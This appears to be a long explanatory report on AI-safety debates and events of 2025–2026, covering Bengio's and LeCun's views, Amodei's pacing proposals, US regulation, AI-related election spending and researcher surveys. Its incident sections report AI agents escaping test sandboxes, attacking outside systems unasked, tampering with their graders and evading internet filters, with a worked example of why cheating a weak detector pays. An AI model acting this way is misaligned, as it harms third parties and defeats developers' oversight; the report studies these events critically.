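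Bengio proposes considering many interpretations of a safety rule and blocking any action that would break the rule under at least one plausible interpretation. This reduces the damage from a badly worded rule but also blocks some harmless actions. An agent might still learn to find loopholes in the system that estimates its risks, and Bengio and his co-authors listed how to prevent this as an open question in their 2024 paper.

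The two designs also help explain the men's advice to governments. LeCun expects controllable AI to come from unfinished research, so he sees restrictions on research as an obstacle to safety. Bengio fears that companies will build dangerous agents before his alternative is ready. He and his co-authors invoked the precautionary principle, which Andreessen wants society to abandon. They hoped that countries would agree on limits more readily if they could get most of AI's benefits without dangerous agents. They thought people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, which is close to LeCun's idea of an AI police, but they first wanted to find out whether anyone could build such an agent safely. They also wrote that technical solutions would not be enough without laws and treaties.

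## The agent incidents of 2026 and the call to slow down

In July 2026, while LawZero and AMI Labs were still developing their alternatives, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be closed. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

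In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader", the program that scored them. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

Other tests went wrong in similar ways. In an Anthropic test, Claude escaped a supposedly sealed environment and got into the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. The UK AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised actions online by Anthropic and OpenAI models. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*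 (2026).

### Two explanations

On 11 September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the agents' behaviour to the way companies train them. He repeated his view that models pick up goals both from the human text they imitate and from the rewards they get later in training. He added that after training, when the rewards stop, models keep acting as if they could still earn them. He uses "seek" only as shorthand for this behaviour and does not claim that models are conscious.

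A larger model with longer training finds better ways to get what its training rewarded. Bengio therefore suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. It would try to stay in operation and gain control of its surroundings, because both help achieve most goals, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Agents with overlapping goals would also work together, which is how he explains coordination that nobody had requested. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as AI improves, unless companies change how they train it. He answers the old objection that a trained system need not resemble an ideal maximiser by arguing that training pushes systems in that direction, at least approximately.

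In November he told CBS News that companies train AI as if they rewarded drivers for arriving early and relied on speed detectors to keep them within the limit. The drivers learn where the detectors are, and clever ones might hack them. Some invented numbers show why this is hard to fix. Suppose an agent passes a test 60% of the time through honest work and 95% of the time by tampering with the scorer, but a detector catches a share *q* of the cheats and gives them nothing. Cheating then pays

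0.95 × (1 − *q*),

which is more than 0.6 whenever *q* is below about 37%. A weak detector therefore leaves cheating as the better strategy. A stronger one makes honesty pay, until the agent learns to hide its cheating and *q* falls again.

The Hugging Face attack also made Bengio expect serious trouble sooner, and LawZero changed its research programme to aim for quicker results. Bengio told AFP (2026) in September that "we're losing control".

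LeCun had a much simpler explanation. He told Fortune that the agents had done exactly what people asked, but that the sandboxes "were leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He thought many AI laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He also blamed effective altruism, which he called "super toxic", for a "paranoia" inside the laboratories that leads to bad decisions. That is a poor explanation for weak sandboxes, because people who are paranoid about AI have more reason than most to build strong ones.

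### What would separate them

Bengio can accept part of LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes leaked, because the agents could not otherwise have reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's tests were also misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). But a leak explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked anyone.

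LeCun may be right that the agents did what people asked, if that means doing whatever raised their score. But that behavior is itself misalignment, because the score did not match what the developers intended. The published findings count against his claim if it means that the agents followed instructions. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, which was not their assignment.

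A better test is to put agents in a simulation, where nothing can leak, and see whether they attack anyway. The UK AI Security Institute did this with an early version of GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, even though nobody had requested it and the targets were out of bounds. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A faulty sandbox cannot explain this result. The increase also fits Bengio's prediction, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the rate without filters is a poor guide to ordinary use.

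It is harder to show that training causes the behaviour. Researchers would need to compare models that differ only in how developers rewarded them. Anthropic has published a test called Siren, which tempts agents to escape from 26 sandboxes and records what makes them more likely to try, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. More real-world escapes will not settle whether training is the cause, since LeCun can attribute each one to a badly built sandbox.

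OpenAI responded as if both men were partly right. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and built tighter sandboxes, but also began to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. The attack was one reason for these changes. Another was that the unreleased Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own safety framework.

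### From a petition to a plan

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison lists among the signatories Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

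The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected objections to the call, including that it was naive about China and that it was odd for an industry to ask Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The second objection is a fair criticism of Amodei, who runs a company, but less fair to a junior researcher. Even Amodei could reply that a company that stops alone mainly loses its place to a rival.

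He had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he went further and called for slower progress. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

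Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the alignment of such weak models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Littman had made a similar point in 2015 about designing airbags before cars existed. Amodei argued that models now misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good explanation of what a delay would achieve, but he overlooks that an earlier pause could have been used to set up the outside checks he now considers the first step.

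His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said that parts of this were legally difficult and needed government support.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

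Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Because laws take time, Amodei wanted companies to set standards in the meantime, but insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

More than 20 researchers outside the companies, including Hinton and Bengio, also raised concerns about the speed of AI progress. That September they published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes progress ever faster. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026).

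A rough calculation shows how much depends on the trend. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. If that length doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June, two years bring six doublings:

16 × 2⁶ = 1,024 hours,

or about six months of full-time work. With the older doubling time of seven months, the result is about 170 hours, or a month. Both figures assume that the trend holds, and that succeeding half the time at well-defined software tasks says something about research.

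### How the others answered

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a company's own tests.

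Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that one company can hold back a product voluntarily, but not that every company will, especially when it is behind its competitors. LeCun, who rejected the case for pacing, told Fortune that Amodei was deluded and "crazy".

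Others objected less to the call to slow down than to who was making it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

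On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for regulation that Anthropic's CEO proposed. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, not only before they sell it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test the models, and officials could block training or release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next one. Models that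 reached a set level of ability would have to meet matching safety standards.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Suppose a company needs 120 days to get from one generation of models to the next, which is about three generations a year. A wait of 90 days on top of that would reduce the number to

365 ÷ (120 + 90) ≈ 1.7.

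The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. But if AI cut the 120 days to 10, the company could produce 36 generations a year without the rule and fewer than four with it. The rule therefore slows development only a little while people do most of the work, and slows it more as AI takes over. Regulators would have to decide which improvements are large enough to trigger the rule. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to thezvi. That would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

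Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may use a new frontier model for safety research but not to make later models more capable. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and plans to move more than a hundred others.

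Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had reason to, since the Washington Post had reported that militants in northern Yemen used Claude while developing guidance software for rockets. Yet the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian site Actualno.

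Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true for Anthropic, but the delay meant much less for frontier AI as a whole, because Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

People on both sides criticized the proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of the principles but thought a determined company could satisfy the rules on paper. He also found that companies were not giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, even the step that Anthropic and OpenAI took voluntarily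 is incomplete.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks had suspected Amodei's motives since at least May 2025. He accepted then that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but said Anthropic was exaggerating it and probably had an agenda. By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker, which plainly sides with him.

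The quarrel intensified in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks then attacked a plan, backed by Amodei and Hassabis, for a testing body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China carried on without such rules, and that only large companies could afford it.

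Amodei replied on X that the effect of regulation depends on the rules. He cited the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and called for stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them. The kind of pacing Anthropic prefers would slow the most advanced models while letting others catch up, which would help Anthropic's challengers at its expense. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation because it requires so much computing. He said fair institutions can spread power, much as formal courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

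Kahn responded to Sacks by pointing to restaurants in San Francisco. The city has more than 3,000, even though food safety rules are probably easier for chains to follow than for small owners. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which only a handful of companies can afford to compete.

Amodei's second essay contains better evidence against the charge. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they followed every rule. A company trying to write the rules for its own benefit would be more likely to ask for the opposite on both points. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing for something else, but gave no details in the post that Freedom Bunker quotes. Evidence of that lobbying would make the charge much stronger.

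Anthropic has a conflict of interest in any case. It told investors in the papers for its share sale that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". On 25 November, Amodei said that "we may want limits" on that process, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is close to Karpf's view.

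### The dispute over open weights

In June the Trump administration temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Although LeCun dislikes Anthropic, he condemned the block at a trade fair in Paris and compared it to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to Kitson (2026) in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*.

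The models were closed, so the episode became an argument for open ones. According to Noqta, the security researcher Niels Provos pointed out that no political order can take away a model that users run on their own computers. This is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to a dangerous model. The British government began to study how losing American models would affect the country.

In July officials faced that problem with K3, a new Chinese open-weight model. The British and American testing institutes both warned that it had significant hacking abilities, according to Forkast. Reports spread that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Jensen Huang organised an open letter from technology companies appealing to Washington in defence of open weights. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but later signed, while Anthropic declined, according to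 Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Amodei explained why in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, which he considered just as dangerous whether or not it published the weights. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping companies from using the outputs of better models to train their own on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

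Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was likely in biology, for much the same reason Bengio gave in 2024. He wanted the question settled by testing each model.

LeCun was not persuaded, and wrote on X on 22 November that since GPT-2, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" so that governments would outlaw open models and "*he* would stay in control". He called this a new medieval obscurantism and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. NDTV noted that historians question parts of the story of the ban, and that a press in Aleppo was printing in Arabic by 1706.

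Anthropic's statement contradicts LeCun on what the company has asked for, and he offered no evidence about Amodei's motives. He has a better point about effects, because compulsory testing could work much like a ban on the most capable open models. If a closed model and an open one could both help someone make a weapon, the closed one might pass a safety test because its developer can monitor users and block requests, while the open one might fail because users can remove its safeguards. Amodei would exempt weaker models, but according to the International AI Safety Report, the best open models trail closed ones by less than a year. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, the exemption will not protect open models for long.

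### What Washington did

Within days, Trump rejected the call to slow down. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He also said "Whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

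But the administration had not ruled out all oversight. In August, Amodei had welcomed reports that it was moving towards tests of frontier models before release. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026). Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises in July 2023.

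The accord came 17 days after Amodei's first essay, and he says it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. The timing makes it plausible that the essay had some influence, and the company heads who had endorsed his idea also signed the accord. No comparable evidence connects the accord to Bengio or Hinton, and it contains nothing like the halt Bengio wants.

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

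Trump had also agreed with Xi Jinping to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded this as a start on his third step. The channel can help each government avoid mistaking an escaped agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

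In November the government adopted a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, a subject the AI Action Plan had raised in 2025. Congress had more ambitious proposals before it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar answered Amodei's second essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei backed three bills intended to restrain China's AI development. By early December, Congress had enacted neither the ban nor Amodei's five principles, and the Democrats were due to take control in January 2027.

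## Election spending for and against AI regulation, 2025 and 2026

Two rival networks of donors spent more than $100 million trying to influence who sits in the Congress that meets in January 2027, which will decide whether proposals like Amodei's become law. Both relied on super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not contribute to candidates or plan their advertising with them.

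### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate voted down the ban on state AI laws. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway. It had $100 million to spend and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who supported them (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push...*). Quiroz-Gutierrez also writes that the group would help counter the warnings of Hinton and Bengio. This links election spending to the scientists' dispute unusually directly, but the description is the reporter's own.

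The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and giving money to allies in both parties. Leading the Future therefore had an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Late in the campaign its backers added Building the Future, for candidates who supported data centres, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

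The advertisements often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on one that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won his primary, but his win is very weak evidence of what his voters thought of AI regulation.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the opposing network, Public First. It also has an arm for each party and a non-profit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors. The non-profit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

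Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, but barred it from spending the money on campaigning. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July that it covered both gifts. Many news organisations had assumed otherwise. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network, according to Sledge.

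Even with the restriction, Anthropic's donation can increase the amount Public First Action may spend on elections. Non-profits of this kind may generally spend up to about half their money on election campaigns, so if all of Anthropic's $40 million goes on public education, the group can spend nearly as much from other donors on elections. Stricter interpretations of the tax rules would lower that amount.

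The networks disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Leading the Future wants one federal framework that pre-empts stricter state laws. Public First Action opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", in Anthropic's words (quoted in WYSU, 2026). A strong enough federal law could in principle satisfy both, though Amodei's proposal to let officials block dangerous models goes well beyond the light rules Leading the Future wants.

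Groups on both sides supported some of the same politicians. Leading the Future endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and Public First Action ran advertisements telling voters to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Both groups promoted Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

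### The Bores primary

The networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. In the June 2026 Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal filings, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

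Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The AI network supporting Bores had spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the technology industry's money "buried" him. The result was not a clear vote against regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

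Leading the Future may still have achieved part of its aim. On the eve of the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought the campaign was really meant to influence other candidates. She said one junior member of Congress would have little effect on the law, but a well-publicised defeat might discourage others from supporting strict rules.

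The victory also hurt the group considerably. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, which its organisers attributed to anger over the spending against supporters of regulation. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, although he had already given that amount earlier in the year. Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October.

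A third group, Guardrails Alliance, entered the campaign in June to oppose the industry's super PACs. It started with $5 million, mostly from technology workers and trade unions, according to Value the Markets' *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics*. Unlike Public First, it has no AI company backing it.

### The November results

A Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit gives the fullest comparison of the two main networks after the election on 3 November.

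| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |
| Main wins | Scott Wiener in California, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Valerie Foushee in North Carolina | Bores's defeat in New York, Jared Moskowitz in Florida |
| Main losses | Bores in New York, Rhett Marques in Alabama | Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina |

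One of the undecided races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, so its total could rise to 43. Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed, were in races that were too close to call the morning after the election, but both men lost. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against each of them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

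The spending figures are less certain than the election results. Public First supplied its own spending figure. Stan cites a total of $79 million for all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is far below the $117 million in the table, but the tracker leaves out races for state office, such as Donalds's, and may leave out advertising that didn't openly ask for votes.

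Public First probably benefited most from the victories of Wiener and Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado and will now help write federal ones. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener and spent $600,000 against the Republican whom Rutinel unseated.

### How much Leading the Future spent on Graham

Leading the Future spent more supporting Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, than it did on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

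Published totals for spending on Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, counts only American Mission's spending. The highest adds spending by Building the Future, which must therefore have spent somewhat under $2.8 million. Miller and colleagues attribute the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future "through two campaign arms", which seems to refer to the same two committees under one name.

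That leaves two figures close to $4.1 million, neither with a breakdown. One is from Bloomberg. The other is from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counts both the primary runoff and the general election. White published it hours after the polls closed, so she may have missed payments that the committees reported late. The best estimate for the whole network is $4.8 million.

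### Why the win rates mislead

Most of the difference between Leading the Future's 85% and Public First's 59% could come from which candidates each group chose. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Some invented chances show how much this matters. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance. It should expect

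40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.2 winners,

or 86%. Another group backs 5 candidates with a 97% chance and 12 with a 45% chance, and should expect

5 × 0.97 + 12 × 0.45 = 10.25 winners,

or 60%. These rates nearly match the real ones, even though the calculation assumes that neither group's money changed a single vote.

White thinks such groups donate to near-certain winners both to improve their win rates and to buy or reward loyalty. That loyalty is uncertain, though. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called after the election for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

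The national swing towards the Democrats also distorts the comparison. They won control of Congress, taking seats in states as conservative as South Carolina and Texas. According to Stan, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win his Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans. Graham might have lost regardless of her views on AI.

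White also found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. She counted $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns, but this total is a poor measure of AI spending because more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money spent in Ohio against Sherrod Brown. Brown, the best-known victim of the method that Leading the Future had copied, won a Senate seat again.

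### What worried the voters

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The result was encouraging for supporters of regulation, but the question didn't distinguish worries about lost jobs or higher bills from fear of catastrophe.

Other polls measured AI's importance to voters in different ways. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise reports that data centres were a major factor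 for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

The clearest opposition was to data centres, whose opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, in places that voted for both parties. This local anger is a bad measure of fear about AI, because people can oppose a data centre for reasons other than what they expect AI to do to the world. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 American adults they surveyed in August 2026 opposed a data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When people explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, the closest of these answers to Bengio's concerns.

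AI also raised worries about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that young union members in Michigan feared they would spend years learning a skill that AI would then make useless. This is one adviser's impression, but Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, described similar fears among his students, including good programmers.

Catastrophic risk did come up in the campaign. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own technology "risks human extinction". General unease about AI may also have turned people against data centres. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having one nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. But people could equally have come to dislike AI because they disliked a local data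 centre. None of these polls shows how many voters feared losing control of AI, so the results are weak evidence of public support for pacing, and much better evidence that politicians can criticise AI companies without losing votes.

### What the new Congress has promised

Several Democrats claimed a mandate to act on AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new House majority "must make it a top priority" to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said she would regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for transparency and accountability.

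These are promises to investigate and to propose laws, and as of December 2026 none commits the party's leadership in either chamber to a particular bill. Foushee's programme is closer to California's SB 53 than to Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so Democrats will need Republican support. They will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Bloomberg concluded that even limited access to lawmakers is valuable to a group that mainly wants to stop or weaken a bill.

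Leading the Future wants a national standard that pre-empts state laws, but the same obstacle blocks it, because it would also need 60 votes. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stand unless the courts strike them down. The group still had just over $20 million after the election and says it will spend again in 2028.

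## How researchers divide, and why

The typical AI researcher is closer to Bengio on the size of the risk but closer to LeCun on whether to slow down, according to the latest figures from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. A government that wants to follow the science on AI needs to know whether more researchers agree with LeCun or Bengio, and these surveys are the best evidence.

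### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led all four editions of the survey. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), her team surveyed 738 authors from two machine-learning conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and nearly the same questions. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

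In the best-known question, researchers estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. By late 2024 the median doubled to 10%, while the average rose only to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. LeCun, who has compared the chance of extinction to that of an asteroid strike, is far below the median.

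The answers depend on the wording. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes when the survey asked how good or bad human-level AI would be. When it asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave more than 10%, depending on the version, according to a passage that IFLScience quotes from the paper. The 13-point difference between the 38% and the 51% from the latest edition therefore doesn't measure a rise in alarm. The median is a better guide to the change.

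Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 (in 2016 the date was 2061). But when asked about machines taking over every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it.

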